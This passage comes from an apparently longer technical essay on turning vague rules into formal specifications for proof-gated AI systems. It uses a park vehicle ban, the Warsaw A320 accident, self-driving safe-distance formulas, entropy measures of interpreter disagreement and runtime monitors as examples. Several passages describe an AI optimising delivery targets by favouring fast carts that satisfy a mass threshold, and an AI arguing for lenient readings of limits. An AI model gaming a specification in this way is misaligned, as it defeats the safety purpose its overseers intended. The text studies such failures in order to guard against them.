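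The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) contains the definition for the A320. The spoilers extended only if both main landing gears carried enough weight to compress their shock absorbers, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots:

$$(\text{load}_L \ge 6300\ \text{kg} \wedge \text{load}_R \ge 6300\ \text{kg}) \;\vee\; (\text{speed}_L > 72\ \text{kt} \wedge \text{speed}_R > 72\ \text{kt})$$

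For the reversers, only the condition on the shock absorbers counted.

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 approached Warsaw as a storm front crossed the airport. The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and flew about 20 knots faster than usual, as their manual advised. They also had a tailwind well above the aircraft's limit. They banked right against the crosswind, so the right landing gear touched down first, 770 m along a 2,800 m runway. The left gear followed nine seconds and 755 m later. During those nine seconds the aircraft was rolling along the runway but did not meet the definition of being on the ground, so the spoilers and reversers stayed locked. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition, began to work about four seconds after the left gear touched down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment and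 caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died.

The investigators ranked the crew's decisions first among the causes, because the crew could still have abandoned the landing, and listed the design of the braking logic as a contributing factor. They estimated that the aircraft would have needed about 310 m more runway to stop. It covered more than twice that distance during the delay, although earlier braking might have been weak on the flooded runway.

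In an ordinary landing, weight on both landing gears is a good sign that an aircraft has landed, but this one was fast and banked, and its wings still carried much of its weight. The spoilers would have shifted that weight onto the wheels, but they could not extend until there was weight on both landing gears. The report does not attribute the delay to a broken sensor or a programming error.

A lower load requirement would have released the spoilers sooner in Warsaw, but it would also have made it easier for a hard bounce to release them before the aircraft had settled. The system also could not detect that its definition fitted badly, because it classified a light touchdown on one side as flight. The pilots noticed that the brakes were not working but could not override the lock, and the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation recommended that Airbus consider an emergency override.

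When the 30 kg threshold is wrong, people notice wrongful refusals sooner than wrongful admissions. The visitor in the exoskeleton knows the gate has refused her and can complain. When the gate wrongly admits a fast 25 kg cart, nobody has a reason to complain until it hits someone. If the engineers adjust the threshold in response to complaints, they will tend to loosen it.

An AI with delivery targets will favour fast carts that pass, so optimisation makes the wrong admissions more common. Dalrymple and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system it governs is good at planning. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. The park's yes-or-no rule meets that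 condition, but the delivery targets still give the AI a reason to favour fast carts.

How badly a proxy fails also depends on how large its errors can get, according to the formal results that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) builds on. Suppose an option's proxy score is its true value plus an error. If very large errors are much rarer than very large true values, the options with the best scores are mostly good. If very large errors are more common, a system that searches hard for high scores will mostly find options with large errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that for complex goals, errors can grow in every direction the proxy leaves unconstrained, and that nobody can tell in advance at what point the proxy will fail. Speed is one such direction for a rule about mass. The argument concerns general-purpose AI, and it is less worrying for a system that dispatches park machines, because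 the engineers can cap speed as soon as they think of it.

### Conservative bounds and the safe following distance

A conservative predicate is meant to be sufficient for safety but not necessary, so its author accepts some needless refusals. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a requirement that an AI have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world, which would rule out mowing a lawn.

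For the park, the engineers could bound the energy of a collision. Let m be the mass of a machine with its heaviest load, including any rider or wearer, and v its top speed:

$$\text{vehicle}(x) \iff \text{powered}(x) \wedge \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 > 100\ \text{J}$$

A 75 kg adult at a brisk walk has a little under 100 joules of kinetic energy. The 25 kg cart has about 1,540, so the gate now blocks it. But the gate also blocks the exoskeleton, which has 120 joules at 1.5 m/s with a 75 kg wearer. A 100 kg powered wheelchair carrying the same person has about 240 joules at 6 km/h, so the rule keeps out ordinary wheelchairs too.

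A more developed bound comes from self-driving cars. The law expects drivers to take "reasonable care", Hart's example of a standard unsuited to a fixed rule. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) nevertheless turned an interpretation of it into formulas, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They wanted the interpretation to agree with how people read the law, to allow normal driving and to be efficient to verify.

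One of their rules is not to hit someone from behind. They call a following distance safe if the rear car will avoid a collision even in the following worst case. The front car brakes at up to B. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, during which it accelerates at up to a, and then brakes at no less than b. If the rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f, the minimum safe distance, in simplified notation, is

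$$d = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right)$$

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance and the last is the front car's braking distance. Suppose that both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Then

$$d = 20 + 1 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5\ \text{m}$$

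If the front car has racing tyres and brakes at 12 m/s², it stops in 16.7 m instead of 25 m, so the safe distance rises to 64.8 m. A rear car that kept 56.5 m has obeyed the rule, but the guarantee no longer applies because the front car brakes harder than the rule assumes. If the rear car accelerates for the full second and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the stationary front car at about 8 m/s. The 56.5 m gap can still prevent a crash, though. If the rear car holds its speed while it reacts and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops with 28 m to spare.

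Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the car ahead brakes harder than assumed. They could have avoided this by letting B go to infinity, which treats every car ahead as already stopped. The distance in the example would then be 81.5 m, and they argue that such a rule would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, because each value determines what drivers may assume about one another. Choosing 8 rather than 12 is therefore partly a decision about how much risk to accept to keep traffic moving.

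When such a bound fails, the failure is easier to see than the one in Warsaw. The assumption is a number in the formula, so a car that measures the car ahead braking at 12 m/s² can detect that its guarantee has lapsed, though it may already be too close. Other assumptions aren't numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first considered a rule that whoever hits a car from behind is responsible. They then noticed that a front car might stop on a hill and roll backwards into the car behind it, so they added a separate definition for cars moving towards each other.

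*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the model, states a safety theorem for each of the two situations. It treats them separately on the assumption that a car has to stop and change gear to switch between them, but a car that rolls backwards down a hill changes direction without changing gear.

The park's bound also relies on the engineers' unstated assumption that machines hurt people only by running into them. A 10 kg robotic mower moving at half a metre per second has just over one joule of kinetic energy, so it satisfies the bound even with its blades spinning among people lying on the grass. The bound is conservative about collisions but does not limit any other kind of danger.

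### A classifier in place of a formula

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to prove that a self-driving car slows down when a stop sign appears in front of it. To express this as a formula about pixels, an engineer would have to capture the position, shape and angle of every possible stop sign, and anybody who could do that would not need machine learning. They proposed training a second network, g, to recognise stop signs. The property of the driving network f then becomes short enough to write down. For every image x,

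$$g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}$$

They tested a prototype on networks trained to read German traffic signs and handwritten digits. The prototype verified various such properties and produced counterexamples when a proof failed.

However, the proof is about g's outputs. If g outputs "no" for a sign half covered in snow, the formula holds whatever the car does.

The engineers would define "vehicle" this way by labeling a few thousand photographs, training a network on them, and having the gate refuse anything the network classifies as a vehicle. Their labels would draw on knowledge they could not put into words. The network would probably recognize the fast 25 kg cart as a vehicle, since it looks like other carts. The visitor in her exoskeleton and the 32 kg cart had the same inventory entry, but they look different in a photograph, so the gate no longer has to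 treat them the same way.

When the first exoskeleton arrives, the network will label it one way or the other, and neither label will reflect a decision by the city. The label might depend on the colour of the frame or the hedge in the background. The engineers can't trace a mistake to a particular clause, so they may not notice it until several similar verdicts look odd together. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks do not share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators could provide reference networks. These measures protect well against the quirks of one dataset, but they do little if no dataset contains an exoskeleton.

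Formal methods can still establish some properties of the classifier itself. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that nobody can formalise when an animal classifier is correct, but they can formalise when it is robust, meaning that small changes to a picture do not entirely change the label. A robust classifier may still give all of these nearly identical pictures the wrong label. According to *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), guarantees for neural networks also often depend on simplified assumptions or heavy computation.

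Xie and colleagues would prefer to restrict proofs to inputs that resemble the training data, because the counterexamples that verifiers find are often unlike anything the network would normally see. Excluding a picture of random static makes sense, but the same restriction could also exclude an exoskeleton, which is unlike the training data too. The guarantee would then not cover the exoskeleton.

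### Several definitions at once

The engineers could keep the mass threshold D₁, the energy bound D₂ and the classifier D₃, and admit a machine only if it is not a vehicle under any of them:

$$\text{admit}(x) \iff \neg D_1(x) \wedge \neg D_2(x) \wedge \neg D_3(x)$$

The fast 25 kg cart passes on mass but fails on energy, so the gate does not let it through. If the classifier mistakes the exoskeleton for a person, the other two definitions still keep it out. In both cases the definitions give different results, which the engineers can log as a sign that the machine is unusual, and a single definition would not give them that sign.

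Requiring a machine to pass all three definitions excludes more harmless machines but lets fewer dangerous ones through. If each definition wrongly excluded one harmless machine in ten, and these mistakes were independent, the three together would exclude about 27% of harmless machines. If each also missed one dangerous machine in ten, again independently, only one dangerous machine in a thousand would get past all three.

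But independence is hard to justify. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the failure rates of backup components multiply only when the failures are independent. People who write definitions in the same office tend to share assumptions. The robotic mower weighs 10 kg and has almost no kinetic energy, and a classifier trained on carts and ride-on mowers may well label it a toy. If it does, all three definitions let the mower in, and their agreement makes a wrong verdict look well supported.

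Another drawback is that one badly chosen candidate definition can override all the others. If somebody adds "anything with wheels", the gate blocks prams. Weighting the candidates by plausibility would avoid this.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that estimates the probability of natural-language statements, including statements that an action will cause a specific harm, instead of defining harm by a formula. A guardrail withholds an output if it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm too far above those of not answering. This approach is closest to level 2 on the ladder, but it uses a probability where level 2 might use only a verdict, so a far-fetched reading of "harm" could get a small weight instead of a veto. The probability still depends on what the predictor has learned, and the paper's safety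 argument does not cover honest mistakes that come from a lack of data, which could include underestimating the danger of an unfamiliar machine.

### Precise terms and broad terms

The engineers still have to choose between a precise term, such as "heavier than 30 kg", and a broad one, such as "dangerous to visitors".

The most practical argument for precise terms is that a proof gate can check only precise terms. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that many interpretations of reasonable care are impossible to verify, because a seemingly innocent action can lead to an accident much later. A precise term also lets a visitor check before leaving home whether her wheelchair is allowed, and lets an auditor find mistakes before deployment. It also prevents an AI trying to get its cart admitted from arguing for a generous reading of a limit such as "30 kg".

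A broad term can cover cases that nobody foresaw. "Dangerous to visitors" applies to the fast cart and to the mower's blades without amendment. A broad term can also follow changes in what people consider acceptable, as the duty of care does when courts decide new cases. It is harder to exploit than a numerical limit, which an AI can satisfy by staying just inside it, although an AI could still learn what persuades the person who applies the term. But somebody has to apply the term each time, and experiments on how people read rules have found that they often disagree about broad ones.

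Whether to define a term precisely depends on the cases it has to cover. A precise definition works well for top speed, because the danger is well understood, a sensor can measure speed, and few fast machines deserve an exception. It works badly for mobility aids, because they vary widely, a wrong refusal does real harm, and the staff at the loan desk can usually tell what a device is for.

The engineers don't have to use the same kind of term for both. They can write "approved(x)" into the formula and make it true only when a member of the loan desk's staff has examined the machine and signed for it:

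$$\text{vehicle}(x) \iff \text{powered}(x) \wedge \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 > 100\ \text{J} \wedge \neg\,\text{approved}(x)$$

The verifier can check the signature as strictly as it checks a mass. A person who can look at the machine decides the broad question of whether it is the sort of thing the city wants in its park. The certificate then proves that somebody approved the exoskeleton, but not that the approval was right.

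## Searching for unforeseen cases before deployment

Loan-desk staff can examine an exoskeleton only after somebody brings one. The engineers would prefer to find such cases before the gate starts operating. They can't list cases they haven't thought of, but they can look for disagreements between formulas written by different people. Suppose two competent people each translate "no vehicle may enter while the park is open" into a formula, and the formulas treat a mobility scooter differently. The English sentence probably left open whether the scooter may enter, and each person decided, perhaps without noticing.

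### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit should be one of the easiest rules to automate, because a program only has to compare two numbers. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, they recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, then had 52 programmers each independently write a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets.

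Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers had two weeks and that their instructions differed by group. One group had to implement "the letter of the law" and a second its intent. A third worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed for accuracy, and also heard a spoken briefing on it.

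Everyone worked from the same speeds and limits, yet the results ranged from no tickets at all to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. At the high end, a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in an hour.

Suppose the sensor takes a reading every second, and the car rolls downhill at 57 mph for 40 seconds where the limit is 55. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 40 tickets. A program that treats the whole stretch as one offence issues one, and a program with a 5 mph tolerance issues none. In the experiment, the car did exceed the limit on hills, even with its cruise control set to the limit.

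Legislators never had to choose between these interpretations, because a police officer with a speed gun takes one measurement and then decides whether to act. The law didn't provide for continuous measurement, so the programmers had to decide what counts as one offence.

The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point with no legal training, so inexperience may explain some of the spread. The overall range also doesn't show how much the written specification helped. Still, the researchers thought such differences could be large unless the authorities take precautions, such as drafting a software specification and testing it rigorously.

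Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) adds that almost none of the programmers wanted to drive on roads where their own programs issued the tickets. One would, if she could add a secret exception for herself. The park's engineers could run a similar test with little effort by asking each formula's author to accept its verdicts on a week of their own trips to the park.

### Trained coders and a shared list of terms

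Witt, Huggins, Governatori and Buckley (2021) ran a similar experiment with people who were better prepared. Three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for duties, permissions and exceptions. They first worked fully independently. They then agreed on a common set of terms and again wrote the rules separately. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) gives the following levels of agreement:

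| What the coders agreed on | Before they shared terms | After they shared terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, exact match | 0–10% | 30–56% |
| Terms, same meaning | about 50% | 85% |
| Rules, exact match | 0% | 10–30% |
| Rules, same meaning | 3% | 26–53% |

A blog report on the conference, *ICAIL 2021*, instead gives a rise in the similarity of the rules from 16% to 38%. The gap may come from different ways of counting, and the researchers listed their non-standard measure of similarity as a limitation. They also had only three coders and no definitive statement of what the legislature had intended. In both accounts, the rules became more alike but still differed a great deal.

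A glossary would therefore not be enough for the park's vehicle ban. Two engineers who share a definition of "vehicle" may still disagree about whether a permit is an exception to the ban or part of the definition, and about which rule prevails when a permit has expired.

However, two different sets of rules can give the same verdicts, such as when one coder splits a provision into two rules and another writes it as one. The copyright figures therefore probably overstate how often the encodings would decide a real dispute differently. The speed-limit experiment doesn't have this problem because the researchers compared the resulting tickets.

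To find missed cases, the engineers should first write their formulas separately and only then agree on terms. Agreeing first makes the formulas more alike, but it also gives everyone the same omissions. If the shared list contains "mass" and "powered" but not "worn", probably none of them will write a formula that separates an exoskeleton from a cart. Their agreement on how to classify the exoskeleton will then look like evidence that the question is easy.

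Who does the encoding also matters. In Escher's *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, individuals and teams of experts in computer science and law built tools to advise members of the public on whether a statute applied to them. In the preliminary results, legal experts and programmers varied considerably in how they understood and encoded the law, what resources they used, and how confident they were. Five engineers from one office will probably disagree less than a group that includes a lawyer and someone from the loan desk, and so will find fewer missed cases.

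### Measuring disagreement among interpreters

Three or four human coders can examine only a limited number of cases, while language models can judge thousands. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used language models to measure how much room a rule leaves for different readings.

In the opening example, GPT-4 operates an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. A passenger tells GPT-4 that the city is under lockdown because of a deadly virus. A couple then gets in and insists on going to the lobby. GPT-4 shuts the doors and keeps the couple inside for their own safety. When told later that some time has passed, it lets them out under the same wording of the law, reasoning that further confinement might do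 more harm than good.

He and colleagues call the problem "interpretive ambiguity". They use the phrase broadly, for vagueness and gaps as well as for words with two meanings. Their measure starts from a scenario s, a set of rules C and a panel of reasonable interpreters, each of whom decides whether the conduct in the scenario complies. If P(y) is the share of interpreters who return verdict y, the disagreement about the scenario is the Shannon entropy of those shares:

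$$D_C(s) = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

Suppose that twelve interpreters consider whether the visitor's exoskeleton may enter under the plain sentence "no vehicles in the park", and nine refuse it while three admit it. Then

$$D = -\tfrac{9}{12}\log_2\tfrac{9}{12} - \tfrac{3}{12}\log_2\tfrac{3}{12} \approx 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81\ \text{bits}$$

Unanimity gives 0 bits, and a 6 to 6 split gives the maximum of 1. The measure rises steeply near zero, so a single dissenter among the twelve already gives 0.41. It is also symmetrical. Nine votes to admit and three to refuse would also give 0.81 bits, so the measure doesn't show which verdict has the majority.

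He and colleagues based their rules on the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023, rewriting 56 of its principles as requirements. For example, "Please choose the response that most supports and encourages freedom" became a duty to support and encourage freedom. The scenarios came from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. They kept only English conversations of intermediate length, about 166,000 in all, and drew a random test set of 5,000. The panel consisted of five openly available models: two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama.

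All five models judged all 56 rules on 1,000 of the scenarios. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. The figure was above 85% for two rules, one about equality and protection against discrimination and one about desiring only humanity's benefit.

The result for the 20 rules is less dramatic than it sounds, because one dissenter out of five is enough to break a consensus. If each model departed from a common answer in 13% of scenarios, independently of the others, the panel would be unanimous only about half the time:

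$$0.87^5 + 0.13^5 \approx 0.50$$

The 85% result is harder to explain away. Five judges tossing coins would fail to agree unanimously about 94% of the time, so the models agreed on those two rules only slightly more often than chance.

He and colleagues then tested whether instructions on how to read a rule reduce the disagreement. They wrote twelve interpretive strategies based on legal practice. Under one, the model reads the rule narrowly, as in textualism, and under another it reads the rule broadly, as in purposivism. The other ten come from more specific canons that courts use. For the five rules that had divided the panel most, each model judged all 5,000 scenarios without guidance and then under each strategy. Entropy was highest or nearly the highest without guidance for every rule. Many strategies reduced it for the rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but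 only a few did for the rule about humanity's benefit.

Without guidance, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, although most read a few rules narrowly. If the city relied on one such model to apply "no vehicles", its leaning would decide some of the doubtful cases. With a panel of models, the engineers could at least see which cases those were.

### Rewriting a rule until the interpreters agree

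The same measure can drive an automatic editor. He and colleagues state the goal as finding the set of rules that minimizes

$$\max_{s} D_C(s) + \lambda\,\Omega(C)$$

The first term is the disagreement on the worst scenario. Ω penalizes undesirable rules, such as those that are very long or very different from the original, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the experiments, the researchers used averages over samples of scenarios, because nobody can search every possible one. For this part, the panel was a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, prompted with each of the twelve strategies in turn. The researchers picked the five rules that divided these twelve interpreters most. They then collected scenarios with an entropy of at least 0.9, meaning that at least four of the twelve interpreters were in the minority.

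In each round, a smaller model receives the rule with three disputed scenarios and proposes ten new wordings. The twelve interpreters judge each wording on a set of disputed scenarios, and the wording with the lowest average entropy goes into the next round. The loop stops after ten rounds, or earlier if a round improves the average by less than 0.01. In a second version, He and colleagues trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with one reward for agreement among the interpreters and another for staying close to the original text.

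They tested the new wordings on the 5,000 scenarios they had held back. The best versions did very well:

| Subject of the rule | Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and similar rights | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
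| Freedom of thought, expression and religion | "respect" | "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first row suggests where some of the improvement comes from. If a user asks for a bread recipe, the reply doesn't oppose torture, so a literal reader might find that it breaks the original rule, while another reader would consider the rule irrelevant to baking. Under the revised rule, both agree that the recipe complies. This is useful because most conversations have nothing to do with torture, and the original rule could cause the same disagreement in each of them.

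But the revised duty is also weaker. A reply that describes a slave market without comment fails to "discourage and oppose" slavery, yet it does not promote or condone it. He et al. acknowledge that forbidding approval is different from requiring denunciation. Seven people compared the rules before and after revision, and most saw no substantial shift in meaning for the versions in the table. This is some evidence that the revisions preserved the rules' general meaning, but it is weaker evidence about rare cases, which reviewers may not think of when they compare two sentences.

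### Why agreement need not mean correctness

A rule that admits every machine has zero entropy in every scenario, and so does one that refuses every machine. Because entropy does not measure whether a verdict is right, an editor that minimizes it will drift towards rules that are easy to apply unless something constrains it. The penalty on large edits constrains it only by keeping the new rule near the old one, which may have been wrong. He et al. accept that their loop does not guarantee agreement with what the rule's author intended, and a revised rule still needs approval from someone with the authority to change it.

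The interpreters may also all make the same mistake. The twelve in the refinement experiment were one model with twelve prompts, so they all had the same gaps in knowledge. If that model lacked information about powered exoskeletons and classified them as a kind of motorbike, a narrow reader and a broad reader would both refuse the visitor. The five-model panel is less likely to share mistakes, but its members come from only three developers and were probably trained on much of the same text.

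A record of real outcomes can expose errors that every interpreter shares. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) finds that people who turn law into code usually check the code against a calculator, the administration's own program or an expert's encoding. The paper instead compares coded rules with outside records, including insurers' decisions. If the city has ten years of the gatekeeper's log, it could do the same. The log would be a good test of how the coded rule handles mowers and wheelchairs, but it would contain no decisions about exoskeletons, because none had come to the gate.

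The entropy measure is useless if the engineers apply it to their own formula. Everyone who understands "powered and heavier than 30 kg" and has the facts will give the same answer, so the entropy will be close to zero even when the formula excludes a visitor it should admit. The engineers have to apply the measure to the city's sentence and compare the panel's verdicts with the formula's results.

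Suppose all twelve interpreters would admit a 32 kg powered hospital bed with a nurse walking beside it, but the formula excludes it. The engineers should then suspect the formula. If the interpreters instead split 7 to 5 over an electric rickshaw for elderly visitors, neither verdict is plainly an error, and the engineers should take the case to the council. In both situations, the formula had already produced a definite verdict that nobody had considered.

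### Searching for a case on which two definitions differ

An average over thousands of scenarios can hide a rare case. If the panel is unanimous on 4,999 of 5,000 scenarios and splits evenly on the last, the average entropy is 0.0002 bits. The engineers need to search for that case directly, as the "max" in He and colleagues' formula would require.

For formal definitions, programs can do this. A satisfiability solver looks for values that make a formula true, or proves that there are none. The engineers could give it their 30 kg threshold and their energy bound and ask for a powered machine that one counts as a vehicle and the other does not. With m for the mass of the machine without a load and v for its top speed, they are looking for values at which exactly one of these is true:

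$$m > 30\ \text{kg} \qquad\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 > 100\ \text{J}$$

The solver might return m = 20 kg and v = 4 m/s. This machine has 160 joules of kinetic energy, which exceeds the energy bound, but it satisfies the mass limit. It could be an electric scooter. The next answer might be m = 200 kg and v = 0.5 m/s, which gives only 25 joules but is far above the mass limit. The engineers then have to work out what kind of machine this could be. It might be a motorized stage for an open-air concert, which the city may well want.

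A naive search would next return a 200.1 kg machine, then a 200.2 kg one, and so on. The engineers can ask for cases that differ substantially from the earlier ones or, in this example, solve for the boundary. The two definitions disagree about machines of up to 30 kg that go faster than √(200/m) metres per second, and about heavier machines that stay at or below that speed. At 30 kg, that speed is about 2.6 m/s, a slow jog.

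Counterexamples would make the careful human audit that Ammann calls for easier, since a council member who couldn't understand the formula can still say at once whether a stage or a scooter should be allowed in. The solver can also prove that two definitions agree on every state of the model, which no panel could show by sampling scenarios.

Comparing outputs has found omissions in coded law. *Grading Executable Legal Rules* describes a family benefits program written in Catala, a programming language for legislation. The program matched the official simulator, and the work revealed that OpenFisca, another system that encodes tax and benefit law, had left out a rule. The researchers also found small choices of interpretation hidden in the code for housing benefits, but through legal analysis and interviews rather than by comparing outputs.

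Comparing outputs can find a rule that one program contains and another lacks, but not a choice that both programs made in the same way or a danger that both ignore. The robotic mower with spinning blades passes both of the park's definitions, so a search for differences between them will never return it.

### Translations that parse but have the wrong meaning

Language models could also make the independent encodings much cheaper. The engineers could have a model translate the city's sentence fifty times instead of hiring three coders, then use the solver to look for cases where the translations differ. How well this works depends on how good the translations are.

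Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety rules for agents that use language models. They concluded that specification is the bottleneck, because translations into formal language are often syntactically valid but semantically wrong. On one benchmark, 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a standard language for planning problems had the correct meaning.

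A translation of the park rule shows how small such an error can be. The city's sentence means that for every machine x and time t,

$$\text{vehicle}(x) \wedge \text{enters}(x,t) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg\,\text{open}(t)$$

If the translator drops the negation sign, it gets

$$\text{vehicle}(x) \wedge \text{enters}(x,t) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{open}(t)$$

The second formula allows vehicles to enter only while the park is open. It parses, and the verifier will check proofs against it as strictly as against the first. The mower that arrives at 17:55, while visitors are still in the park, now gets a valid certificate, and the one that arrives after closing time does not.

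Anybody who tries a single case will notice this error. It is harder to notice when a translator writes "inside(x,t)" instead of "enters(x,t)". The new rule also forbids a mower that drove in at 7:55 from working after the park opens at 8:00. The two formulas agree about every machine that stays outside. It isn't obvious which one the city would choose, so the engineers would have found an open question as well as a possible mistranslation.

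If about 30% of translations are correct and the errors are independent, then among five translations the chance that at least one is correct is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

The engineers would usually have a correct formula among the five translations, but they wouldn't know which one it was. Voting could easily pick a wrong one, since most of the translations are wrong and a natural misreading will tend to recur. Comparing the translations is more useful than voting, because each difference gives the engineers a concrete case to decide. In the remaining 17% of attempts, all five are wrong. If they are wrong in the same way, the solver finds no difference and the engineers may feel safer than they should.

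These percentages are rough because they come from a benchmark about planning tasks, and translating a safety rule may be easier or harder. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty, noting that each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. Language models have also been improving quickly, so newer ones may well do better. A better translator would help with the missing negation sign, but less with the choice between "inside" and "enters" if the city had never decided between them.

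### Cases that the search cannot describe

Each of these searches depends on its source of cases. The 52 programmers had data from one commuter's car, so they did not have to decide what to do about an ambulance. The scenarios used by He and colleagues were existing English conversations between people and a chatbot. The solver can vary only the quantities that appear in the definitions, so it will never generate a case with a drone over the lawn.

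Statistics can give a false sense of coverage. If the engineers draw 5,000 scenarios at random and find no wrong verdict, they can be 95% confident that the rate of wrong verdicts in that pool is below about 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%. For a gate that makes 100,000 decisions a year, this still allows up to about 60 mistakes a year. The bound also applies to the gate only if the pool resembles what will come to the park, and scenarios that the engineers write from last year's visitor records will leave out new kinds of machines.

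Engineers can find some of the cases their world model leaves out by first generating scenarios in ordinary language. A language model that is free to write anything may well produce "a drone hovers three metres above the picnic area". An engineer who tries to enter this scenario into the world model may then find that it has no field for height. This failure is more informative than a wrong verdict because it points to a missing variable. The engineers should therefore keep the scenarios they cannot encode rather than discard them as badly formed.

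Even then, the language model can only build scenarios from ideas it can express. Those ideas can include things that do not exist yet. Novelists wrote about soldiers in powered suits decades before anyone could buy an exoskeleton, so a search in ordinary language might have found the visitor's case long before she arrived. For surprises of Waismann's kind, no one has yet written a sentence that describes the case, and a longer search in existing language will not produce one.

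## Detecting an unforeseen case during operation

Some cases will first appear while the gate is operating, however long the engineers search beforehand. A gatekeeper might notice that a visitor with motors on her legs is unusual, but a verifier cannot, because it checks only whether a proof follows from its premises, not whether those premises are true of the park. Designers of proof-gated systems therefore add a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks during operation whether observations still fit the assumptions behind the certificate.

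### Comparing observations with assumptions

In ARIA's original thesis, Dalrymple describes the typical claim in a certificate as a conditional. If condition A holds of the system's state x at time t₀, then the probability that condition B holds at a later time t₁ lies within a stated range:

$$A(x(t_0)) \;\Rightarrow\; p_{\min} \le \Pr\big(B(x(t_1))\big) \le p_{\max}$$

For the mower that leaves at 17:50, A includes "it keeps to its listed range of speeds" and B is "it is still outside the park at 18:00". The proof shows that B follows from A, but only observation can show whether A is true. The thesis therefore calls for a monitor that compares incoming data with the model, especially with the safety proof's assumptions about the surroundings.

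Suppose the route from the depot to the entrance is 900 m long. The model's journey time of 12 to 15 minutes implies a speed of 60 to 75 m per minute, so at 17:52 the mower should be 120 to 150 m from the depot. If the records understate its top speed and it is on course to arrive at 17:57, it will be about 257 m away. The monitor can raise an alarm five minutes before the mower arrives, even though the certificate is still valid.

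Claims about probabilities take longer to check. If a certificate gives each delivery at most a 0.1% chance of blocking a path, one blocked path doesn't contradict it. But if five of the first 1,000 deliveries block a path, the engineers should suspect the model, because the chance of five or more would be at most about 0.4% if the certificate were correct and the deliveries were independent.

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the idea to a self-driving car. The car must satisfy a full set of driving rules in the scenarios its designers modelled, and a smaller core of safety rules everywhere else. The model covers the car's other components, the road, the weather, the time of day and the behaviour of other road users. Monitors check whether the car is still within its "operational design domain", the conditions it was built for. If it is not, a backup system takes over.

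A monitor can also check the reasoning behind a definition, if someone wrote it down. The park's engineers chose 30 kg because they assumed that light machines are slow. If they add "no machine under 30 kg exceeds 10 km/h" to the list of monitored assumptions, the 25 kg cart sets off an alarm when it reaches 11 km/h. The formula still classifies the cart as harmless, but the engineers learn that their reason for the formula has failed. This seems to me the easiest protection against open texture that a monitor offers, since it requires only one sentence per threshold, though it doesn't cover assumptions that the engineers didn't notice they were making.

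 Ammann's 2026 thesis for the same programme keeps run-time monitoring, and Ammann describes it there as "defense-in-depth", an extra layer behind the proof.

### Verdicts before the end of a run

A monitor often has to assess whether a system complies with a rule before all the evidence is available. Suppose the rule is that no vehicle enters until a warden reports that the visitors have left. At 17:55 no vehicle has entered and the warden has not reported, so the system has not broken the rule but still could.

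Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, gave monitors a third verdict for this situation. They worked with linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as "always" and "until". If u is the sequence of events so far and φ is the rule, the verdict is

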